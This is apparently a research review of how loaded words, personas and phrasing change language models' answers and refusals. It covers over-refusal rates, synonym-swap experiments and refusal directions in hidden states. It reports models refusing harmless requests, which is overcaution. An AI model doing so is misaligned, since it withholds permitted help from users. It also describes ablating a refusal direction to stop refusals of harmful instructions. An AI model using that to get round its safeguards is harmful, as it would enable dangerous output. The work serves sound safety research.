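With no added phrase, the models tried to follow both instructions 87% of the time and followed only the second 4% of the time. Adding lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, of the same length as the phrases raised the rate of following only the second to 26%. Appeals to emotion, friendship or returned favours each raised it to about 45%, and claims of authority and override commands raised it to 55%. Emotional appeals therefore seem to add 41 points compared with no text, but only 18 compared with filler. The filler was an imperfect control, because the two Qwen models sometimes used it as a label in their answers.

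The 13 types of phrase ranked similarly across models, and claiming to be owed a favour was among the strongest. Wording within a type still made a large difference. The ten most effective phrases got the model to follow only the second instruction at least 74% of the time, while the ten least effective, including "Please don't abandon me with", did so less than 11% of the time. The results do not show which word was responsible because whole phrases were tested. The phrase also always came before the last instruction. In early trials with the phrase before the first instruction, models mostly tried to follow both, so the measured influence depends partly on the instruction after the phrase coming last.

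A neutral control can also remove an apparent effect altogether. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted choice instead of writing text. Adding a note that the assistant that wrote one answer was, for example, homosexual or a refugee typically changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. A note that it was a software engineer changed about 4, and without this comparison the first result could have been mistaken for prejudice.

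### Arbitrary variation and directional shift

Models also change their answers after rewordings that carry no load. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 model judges the same items under two versions of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one version unchanged, to see how often each judge agreed with itself. The cost of rewording is the difference:

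agreement between the two wordings − agreement on the repeated wording

Subtracting the disagreement a judge shows on a repeated prompt can change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. When rating how well summaries hold together, Claude Haiku gave the same score under both wordings 79% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 62%. But Claude Haiku agreed with itself almost perfectly on a repeated prompt, so the new wording lowered its agreement by about 21 points. DeepSeek agreed with itself only 67% of the time, so the new wording lowered its agreement by about 5 points, with an interval that includes zero. This smaller drop doesn't show that DeepSeek is robust, because its agreement was already so low that it had little room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task.

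A difference that survives this test may not be a directional shift, meaning a change toward the side the word signals. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 policy questions in two versions, one with each side's vocabulary, and 20 answers change. If 10 move toward the side whose words the question used and 10 move away from it, the model is sensitive to wording but shows no overall shift toward either the side signaled or the opposite side. If 18 move toward that side and 2 move away, the words are shifting the answers toward the side they signal. Counting changed answers can't distinguish these two results, because the total is 20 in both.

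In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use this design for political terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and score whether answers move toward the side that favours the term. They acknowledge that the paired terms are not strict synonyms and may carry different assumptions, which they count as part of the political signal. That choice is reasonable, but a shift toward one side could then be partly a fair response to a slightly different question, as with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

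### A moral bias that came mostly from the answer format

Sometimes the effect is real but researchers attribute it to the wrong cause. A model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should say "no" when asked whether it opposes that action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models too often give the same answer to both questions, a tendency the researchers called yes–no bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that "no" is a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options, and that any of the three could lead the model to favor it. He varied them separately across 20 moral dilemmas and ten models, in 1.35 million trials.

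Let d be how much more often a model supports an action when "yes" is the supporting answer than when "no" is. A consistent model has d = 0, and one that always says "no" has d = −1. Measuring d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first separates two of the causes:

effect of the word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

effect of position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

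For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off, d was −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a bias toward the option printed last, which was also "no", accounted for the other 0.21. To test the verdict separately from the words, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied which label meant what. The model then showed no clear preference for approving or rejecting, so its apparent reluctance to endorse things was mostly a preference for the word "no".

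GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite problem. Its d was close to zero, so it would have passed the usual test, but with neutral labels it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A near-zero result can also come from the choice of questions, because these pulls mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Similarly, a word's effect on refusals may not show up with a prompt that the model always or never refuses.

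To fix this, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had another model classify them. Two classifying models from different companies gave the same classification to 99.3% of the answers and never put an answer on opposite sides.

### When the judge reacts to the word

Classifying answers works less well when the scoring method is itself sensitive to loaded words. The simplest method counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It misclassified GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster because the answer began with condolences. On XSTest's safe questions, this method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2%, compared with 8.4% when Röttger and colleagues read the answers themselves and included partial refusals. This error is a particular problem in experiments on emotion words. If "terrified" makes a model's answers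 more sympathetic, the method may count more refusals even though the model refuses no more often.

Model judges avoid that mistake, but loaded words can affect their verdicts. Cui and colleagues noticed that their voting models labeled some harmless prompts toxic because of certain keywords. The researchers had a model without safety moderation answer those prompts, and kept a prompt if the voting models labeled the answer safe.

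Tone can influence judges even more. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers and rewrote the clearer answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. A typical typed decision model then chose that answer in 42% of verdicts, down from 99%, and ordinary language models from 2026 showed the same bias. But an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so some of the verdicts against the rewritten answers may have been right.

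Researchers can check a judge by removing the suspect words from the answers and scoring them again. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced "man" and "woman" with neutral terms, and the pattern of results barely changed (a correlation of about 0.99). Researchers can also ask the judge a narrower question. Zhang and colleagues asked only whether an answer contained a sentence in which the assistant said it could not, would not or was not allowed to do the task. Judges from three model families agreed almost completely, but this definition still counts an answer as a refusal if the model says it cannot help and then does so.

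## How often do alarming words make models refuse harmless requests?

When Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, some well-known models refused harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the test's safe questions and partly refused another 22%, far more than GPT-4 did. Newer models answer nearly all of these questions, but alarming words still make small open models refuse harmless requests, and harmless requests still trigger the filters around some of the most capable models.

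### Over-refusal in late 2026

Developers now report over-refusal in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless prompts about 16 sensitive subjects, including illegal drugs and eating disorders, in seven languages (*System Card*, 2026). The model refused none when testers accessed it directly, as software developers do, and 0.34% on Anthropic's consumer site, which gives it extra safety instructions. Among the five Claude models compared, Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, 1.54% on the consumer site.

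Every model that Anthropic tested with and without the extra instructions refused harmless requests slightly more often with them. But the instructions also reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%.

These low rates depend on the choice of prompts. On FalseReject, the harder set of harmless questions, current models still refuse at least 15%. A model that refuses nothing in a test may still be sensitive to alarming words. Replacing those words with milder ones can't reveal this, because the refusal rate is already zero.

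OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless cybersecurity requests in its coding tool than Sonnet 4.6 did, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

The system card's figures also leave out the filters that check requests and answers when the public uses the model. When these filters blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, the request went to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

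Anthropic has since loosened some of these filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic expects it to keep blocking some harmless work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards for the current version.

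When Fable blocks a biologist's question, the block is therefore more likely to come from a filter than from the model itself. Either a word or the subject may have triggered the filter, and if it was the subject, a synonym would not help. The published rates do not separate these two causes.

### Replacing one word

Open models are easier to study because researchers can run them without a company's filters. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models from four developers. In the synonym experiment described earlier, they deleted the words of each prompt one at a time to find which one to replace. Replacing that word with a synonym cut refusals of harmless prompts by 3 to 28 points.

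The researchers then tried a quicker method. For each model, they ranked a large vocabulary once by how strongly each word pushed the model toward refusal. In each prompt, they then replaced the highest-ranked word that had a suitable near-synonym. The table shows the results for about 250 harmless prompts that most of the models refuse, and for XSTest's safe questions. The number before "B" in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

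| Model | Refusal before the change | Drop after replacing the highest-ranked word | Drop after replacing an inert word | Drop on XSTest's safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33% | 15 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63% | 25 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93% | 28 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 23 points | 2 points | 10 points |
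| Qwen3.5-27B | 90% | 29 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 5 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 88% | 26 points | 2 points | 13 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 48% | 20 points | 3 points | 11 points |

The swap removed between a quarter and a little under half of each model's refusals, so a single word is usually not the whole cause. Llama's absolute drop looks small mainly because it refused few of these prompts before the swap. The drops on XSTest were much smaller, which suggests that the main results are partly due to choosing prompts that models often refuse.

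The caution about synonyms applies even more strongly here. GPT-6 Luna rated only 33% of these swaps as leaving the request the same, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 53% that way. Among the swaps that passed GPT-6 Luna's check, refusals fell by 5 to 19 points. The words that most increase refusals often express what the user wants, so they are hard to replace without changing the request.

Removing the original word mattered more than which synonym replaced it. Substituting a random suitable synonym cut refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-ranked one instead cut them by only 2 to 8 more.

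In 57 prompts, the deletion method picked out a phrase such as "without getting caught" instead of a single word. Deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. These drops are weaker evidence of overreaction because the phrase is a real clue to intent, even if someone planning a surprise party might also use it. GPT-6 Luna classified fewer than one in seven of these deletions as leaving the request unchanged.

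Wording also affects how often these models refuse harmful requests, so their safety depends partly on the user's choice of words.

### Adding an unrelated word

Unlike replacing a word with a synonym, adding a stray word to the end of a request should not change what is being requested. But as described earlier, ten high-ranking words tested by Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate on harmless prompts by an average of 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The ten included "rapist", "pornographic" and "antisemitic", and the refusal rate ranged from 26% to 58%, depending on the word.

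In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request. For example, if someone asked for a packing list and typed "pornographic" at the end by mistake, the model might refuse to write a pornographic packing list. A careful reader would notice that the word made no sense there and would ignore it or ask about it, though the model's reading has some basis, since people do add a last word to say what kind of answer they want.

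The effect also appeared in the other models. The researchers added unrelated harm words to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. A word at the end raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points, and a word in the middle raised them by 0 to 21. Refusing these prompts was not itself a mistake, but the models should not have refused more often because of an unrelated word.

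Larger models were not more resistant. Among the five Qwen models, an alarming word at the end of the prompt added 10 points to the refusal rate of the smallest and 49 to that of the largest. The largest had the biggest increase of all eight models, even though it could reliably name the stray word in 127 of 129 prompts when asked in a separate chat.

### Which words rank highest

The researchers built the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B by adding each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. They measured how far each word moved the model's hidden state toward refusal and averaged the results. They call the highest-ranked words "feared", although the ranking doesn't measure emotion.

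Sexual terms, words for child abuse and rape, slurs and words for violent crimes pushed the model most strongly toward refusal. "Hack" ranked at the 99th percentile, "gun" at the 98th and "bomb" at the 97th, with roughly 2,000 words above it.

One possible reason is that "bomb" is common in news, history and figures of speech, so it is weak evidence of a harmful request. Explicit sexual terms may have fewer innocent uses in the conversations developers use for training. The experiment did not test this explanation, which does not fit every word. For example, people mostly use "antisemitic" to condemn prejudice, and victims and journalists need the word "rapist". A high rank shows that a word makes refusal more likely, but not that people who use it tend to mean harm.

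The ranking of words also depends on the prompts. In a second ranking, based on 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile, "hack" to the 49th and "shoot" to the 25th. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This resembles Asch's finding that a word's effect depends on the words around it. A weapon word may have a larger effect when the rest of the prompt already sounds dangerous.

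The first ranking predicted the model's behaviour better than the second. The researchers tested it by adding 40 words from across the list to 64 new prompts, half of them harmless, that the model refused about half the time. Words from the top 1% raised the refusal rate by 37 points, and words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 17. Words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton" were high in the second ranking, but adding them did not change the refusal rate.

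Each of the other seven models got its own ranking. Their correlations with the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B ran from 0.36 for Phi-4-mini to 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the Qwen models agreed most with one another. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be practically zero:

71,583 × 0.01⁸ ≈ 0.000000000007

The models therefore share some words that make refusal more likely, but most of the about 700 words in the top 1% of each model's list are not common to all eight. The best way to find a model's oversensitive words is to test that model, although for two of the seven other models, the Qwen3.5-4B ranking predicted refusals slightly better than the model's own.

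### Words that fail to reassure

Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words by hand that suggest a respectable purpose, expecting them to lower refusal, but none of the six groups of words did so reliably. The groups were educational, professional, fictional, defensive, authorization, and containment words. Fictional words lowered refusal the most, by 3 points, which could have been chance, and containment words raised it by about 7 points.

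The words that did lower refusal of harmless prompts mostly described a style of writing, and the model usually treated them as instructions and answered in that style. The stray alarming words caused trouble for the same reason. In both cases, the model treated the last word as a description of the answer it should give.

People probably guess badly because they imagine how a word would affect another person. To a person, "professional" suggests a good reason for asking. A model has learned from examples in which the word may have appeared in harmful requests as often as in innocent ones, and a word about containment may add a mention of danger to the prompt. The competition students who got more refusals when they explained their authorization may have had the same problem. Neither experiment traced the effect to training, so this explanation is a guess.

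### How far the results reach

All eight models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, whereas Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers. Reasoning might help a model recognize that a word is irrelevant, but it might also lead it to produce arguments for refusing.

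Every prompt and word was in English, and the ranking tested words only at the end of a prompt. Most of the harmless prompts came from a set whose makers chose prompts that models refuse, so the results show how much a word can matter when a model is already inclined to refuse. Measuring how often alarming words lead to refusals for ordinary users would require a sample of real requests.

### Personas and phrasing

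Models can also refuse harmless requests for reasons that have little to do with alarming words. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared four such causes: the model, the task, the phrasing of the prompt, and the persona, meaning the type of person the model has to answer as. They tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, most of them older than the models in the word experiments.

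The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive. The prompts asked how a persona, such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person", would answer. With 15 personas and nine phrasings, testing every combination on every text would have taken too long, so the researchers drew ten random combinations for each text.

Refusal rates depended most on the model, followed by the task, persona and phrasing. On the offensiveness task, they ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B. The average across all models was 14.7% for the offensiveness task, 5.6% for the politeness task and 1.4% for the logic task. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

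The persona still affected refusal rates, which averaged 14.7% for "Black" and 12.3% for "White", compared with 4.3% for "man" and 4.2% for "able-bodied". The average was 8.3% for "Muslim" and 5.6% for "Christian". Since the rates for "Black" and "White" were close, the models seem to have reacted more to the mention of race than to one particular group.

A regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, allows a rough comparison of persona and task. The estimated odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) were about 14 times as high for "Black" as for the baseline persona, and about 64 times as high for the offensiveness task as for the logic task.

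Personas overlap with loaded words because they use identity words such as "Black", "Muslim" and "transgender". Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" changes only one word of the prompt, and that change causes the difference of about 3 points. But it also changes the question being asked. A model that declines to say how a Black person would rate an insult may be avoiding a stereotype, and some people would consider that refusal reasonable.

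Average effects also hide how the causes combine. Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness prompts that had a persona and almost none of those without one. When the prompt had a persona and left the form of the answer open, it refused about 40%. Open-ended prompts made up about a third of the total, so they account for nearly all of its refusals:

40% / 3 ≈ 13%

Qwen1.5-32B followed the same pattern. These two models refused often only when the prompt combined the persona with the open phrasing. Llama2-13B, by contrast, refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts even without a persona.

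Some of the open-ended refusals may be measurement errors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by their opening words, which included "No" followed by a comma or full stop. But some prompts asked whether a person "would" choose one of several labels, and a real answer could also begin with "No".

Refusal rates in the word experiments also differed widely between models. On nearly the same harmless prompts, Qwen3.5-9B refused 94% and Llama-3.2-3B refused 13%. This 81-point gap is almost three times the largest drop in refusal rate from replacing a single word.

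## What happens inside a model between the word and the refusal?

Researchers compare hidden states, mostly in small open models, to find out how a loaded word changes a model's answer, because refusal counts can show only that it does. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they have examined most closely, the word's own hidden state already carries its association with harm. The push toward refusal comes mainly from later layers, at the very end of the prompt.

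Each layer of a language model first moves information between tokens, usually through attention, which gives each token a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. A component called an MLP then changes each token's hidden state separately. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so a loaded word can affect that prediction only by changing that hidden state. Chat models add a few marker tokens after the user's text, so the last token is a marker.

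### A single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

refusal direction = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

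The researchers calculated this direction at every layer and for each marker token after the instruction, and kept the version that controlled refusal best on other prompts. Removing it from the hidden states stopped most refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its stated reason was that the poses could strain the body. It actually refused because the researchers had added the direction, so a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the cause.

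Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks the model cannot do and of harmless questions. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the same model's refusal direction into two components. Strengthening one produced warnings about dangerous content, while strengthening the other produced vaguer deflections. Their effects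 at different layers suggested two separate circuits.

Over-refusal may also involve its own directions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The direction for these mistaken refusals varied from task to task, and its cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests averaged only about 0.41. Removing the harmful-request direction reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones, so removing it is a poor remedy for over-refusal.

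However, the general direction contributes to some refusals of people who have asked for nothing harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) calculated it from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. This direction still helped predict which posts disclosing suicidal thoughts a model would refuse to engage with. Interventions on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B suggested that it also helped cause those refusals. Suppressing refusal made the models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Over-refusals could therefore involve both part of the general direction and something specific to the task.

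### Crossed differencing

Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic, purpose and vocabulary all at once, so a direction calculated from them cannot isolate the effect of one word. Zhang and colleagues used minimal pairs instead. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They added every word to the end of every prompt, one at a time, which gave 96 × 24 = 2,304 comparisons. In each comparison, they subtracted one hidden state from the other:

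D = state with the harm word − state with the neutral word

As with refusal rates, subtracting the neutral version cancels the effect of adding any word at all. The researchers then split each difference into four parts, a method they call crossed differencing:

shift = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The prompt is p and the pair of words is w. The shared part, μ, is the average of all 2,304 shifts. A(p) is the average shift for prompt p minus μ, and B(w) is the average shift for word pair w minus μ. I(p, w) is what remains of the shift for that combination of prompt and word pair.

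Suppose a shift were a single number, and there were only two prompts and two pairs of words. In the first prompt, "bomb" causes a shift of 7 and "illegal" a shift of 3. In the second, both cause a shift of 3. The overall average is 4. The first prompt averages 5, so its prompt part is 1, and "bomb" also averages 5, so its word part is 1. The overall average and these two parts add up to 6, so the remaining 1 of the shift of 7 is interaction. A real shift is a list of thousands of numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

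The researchers measured the states late in the network, at the last two tokens before the answer. The table shows each part's share of the total squared size of the shifts in Qwen3.5-4B.

| Part of the shift | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts and words | 30% | 21% |
| Specific to the prompt | 32% | 33% |
| Specific to the word | 15% | 16% |
| Interaction | 23% | 30% |

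At the second-to-last token, the shared part was twice as large as the word part, so different harm words moved the state in much the same way. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the shared part. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

But the shared part is less than a third of the total. The prompt part and the interaction together make up more than half, so the same word has a rather different effect in different prompts.

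To test whether the shared part depended on the particular prompts and words used to calculate it, the researchers recalculated it from some of them and tested it on combinations in which both the prompt and the word were new. In 95% of these combinations, the shift pointed in the same direction as the shared part. After the researchers adjusted for the average effect of each prompt and each word, combinations with a larger shift in this direction also tended to have a larger rise in refusals (a rank correlation of 0.65).

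### Changing the dose

The shift along the shared direction might still only accompany refusal without causing it. The researchers therefore changed the hidden states directly in all eight of their models, using a direction calculated separately for each:

new state = old state + a × μ

The dose, a, is 1 when the change equals the average shift that a harm word causes in that model. The change was made once, at the last two tokens of the prompt.

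Subtracting 1.5 doses from prompts that ended in a stray harm word lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points. This undid from 41% of the word's effect in Llama-3.2-3B to 92% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini. Adding 1.5 doses to the same prompts without the word raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 points. Halving these amounts always produced a smaller effect in the same direction.

Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points. That may be too weak a test, because a random change might hardly affect the model. The researchers therefore enlarged a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real one did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the original size. The real direction still changed refusals more in every model.

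This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, but the direction is far from the only cause. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Subtracting half a dose of the direction lowered that by 2.9 points, and three doses lowered it by 21.5, so the model still refused about two-thirds of them. The remaining refusals may depend on the task-specific directions that Maskey and colleagues describe. Or a direction calculated from stray words at the end of a prompt may miss some of what happens when an alarming word is part of the request.

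### Early recognition and late effect

Zhang and colleagues also traced the source of the shift in Qwen3.5-4B. At the harm word's own token, 70% to 88% of the difference is specific to that word, and the difference there hardly predicts refusal. At the end of the prompt, the part shared across harm words is larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onward, and layers 18 and later produce nearly all of the movement along the shared direction.

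MLPs produce 73% of that movement. Another 24% comes from Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for ordinary attention that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each token. Qwen3.5-4B uses it in 24 of its 32 layers. Ordinary attention in the other eight layers produces 3% of the movement, and only 1% comes from that attention taking information directly from the harm word.

The model can still make substantial use of the word despite the 1% figure. An MLP has access only to the hidden state of its own token, so information about the word must first reach the end of the prompt through DeltaNet or attention. That information seems to arrive in a form that does not yet favour refusal, and the MLPs then convert it into one that does.

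How far a word's hidden state points along the refusal direction barely predicts how strongly the word will push the model toward refusal. But a simple statistical model that uses the whole hidden state predicts the push well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The relevant information is therefore present early, but not along the direction that later affects refusal.

This account of the timing and the shares in the table are based on one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. The dose experiment covered all eight models, but nobody has shown that MLPs account for most of the effect in the other seven. Qwen3.5-4B is also a slightly awkward model for judging the role of attention, because three-quarters of its layers don't use standard attention.

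An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, shows a hint of a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states for harmful requests and for harmless ones that models tend to refuse. The two groups looked distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. However, such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be easy to tell apart in the full hidden state.

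### The earlier attention account

An earlier explanation was that models pay too much attention to harmful words. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with matched questions from XSTest, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. They asked each model to classify the question as safe or unsafe, and estimated how much the word "kill" contributed to the prediction:

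importance = attention to the word × sensitivity of the prediction to that attention

The calculation adds up the word's importance across the attention heads in a layer and ignores the sign. The word was about as important in the safe question as in the unsafe one. Shi and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on the harmful word instead of the whole sentence. An instruction that stressed safety made the word more important in every layer.

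Zhang and colleagues found no extra attention to harm words. In Qwen3.5-4B, total attention from the end of the user's message was 7.17 to the harm word and 7.36 to its neutral partner, a difference that could be due to chance. Differences in attention also did not predict which prompts the model would refuse.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The earlier study put the same word in safe and unsafe questions, while the later one replaced the word and left its context unchanged. A model could give "kill" the same attention in both of XSTest's questions, and give "garden" just as much if it replaced "kill". Without a neutral word for comparison, equal importance in safe and unsafe questions doesn't show that the word gets too much attention. A word that gets ordinary attention can also have a high importance score if the prediction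 depends heavily on the information that attention brings.

The experiments also measured different things, since classifying a question as unsafe is not the same as refusing to answer it. Both studies fit the shortcut account's claim that a harmful word can strongly influence a model whatever surrounds it. The account's claim that models attend too much to such words does not hold for Qwen3.5-4B. It may still hold for Llama 2, where ordinary attention has a larger role, but testing that would require the missing neutral words.

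### A judgment of harm or a readiness to refuse

A loaded word could make a request seem more harmful to the model, or it could only make the model more likely to refuse. As noted earlier, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models sometimes refuse requests they internally classify as harmless. The evidence comes from hidden states at the last token of the user's text and at the last marker token before the answer. When a model refused a harmless request, the hidden state at the user's last token resembled those of other harmless requests, but the one at the final marker resembled those of refused requests.

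The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the user's last token by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not use refusals alone to distinguish the two directions' effects. They therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

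The second of these results is weaker than it seems. A reader of the researchers' post about the work pointed out that answering "No" is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words with a refusing meaning, whatever the context. "No" is such a word, so the direction may have favoured it as an answer. In that case, the unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model's judgment of harm had changed. Huang's yes–no questions about moral dilemmas had the same problem, but the change to "Certainly" and the comparison of hidden states do not.

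Researchers often read a model's judgment of harm from its hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes with at least 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt labeled 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as malicious. The probes also relied on sentence patterns. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still labeled most of the new versions malicious. The judgment of harm that a probe appears to find may therefore be partly a reaction to wording.

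This objection is weaker when the harm reading stays low, because a probe that overreacts to alarming words should give a high reading. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a Qwen model refused 59% of harmless but alarming prompts, although their average harm score was only 0.23. The average was 0.04 for ordinary harmless prompts and 0.98 for harmful ones. The alarming prompts scored somewhat higher than ordinary ones, so their wording may have affected the harm reading as well as refusal. But the model refused them far more often than one would expect from such a low score.

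In a later experiment on what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took 42 matched pairs of requests and copied parts of the hidden state from one request in each pair to the other in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Copying a wider range of moral content had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. If refusal in OLMo-3 depends on such a narrow signal, a loaded word that raises the signal could cause a refusal even when the model's broader moral assessment is favourable. However, the experiment did not vary single words. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broader moral content, and there were too few pairs to tell for Qwen2.5-7B.

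None of these experiments measured whether swapping a neutral word for a loaded one changes a model's judgment of harm. The hidden states in Zhang and colleagues' experiment fit a change in readiness to refuse somewhat better than a change in that judgment. Their harm word was the last word of the user's text, where the 2025 work found that models represent harmfulness. The difference in hidden states at that word hardly predicted refusal, while the difference at the final markers predicted it well. But a hidden state at the word's own token mostly reflects which word it is, which could hide a change in how the model judges the whole request.

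The refusals suggest the opposite. As described earlier, Qwen3.5-4B nearly always misread the stray word as part of the request, and it may well judge the misread request more harmful. Asking the harm question about both versions of each prompt, with answer labels that do not include "No", would help settle this. If the harm answers stayed the same while refusals rose, the word would be causing refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

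## Why does safety training tie refusal to words, and what loosens the tie?

A model learns its reaction to a loaded word in training, whether the word changes its judgment of harm or only its readiness to refuse. Any feature that many harmful training requests share can become a cue for refusing, including phrases unrelated to the harm.

### Learning cues instead of intent

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, by Xue, Qi and colleagues, gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is wrong, but training pairs the refusal with the whole request, so the model may learn to refuse when it sees "create a video", or even "can you help me".

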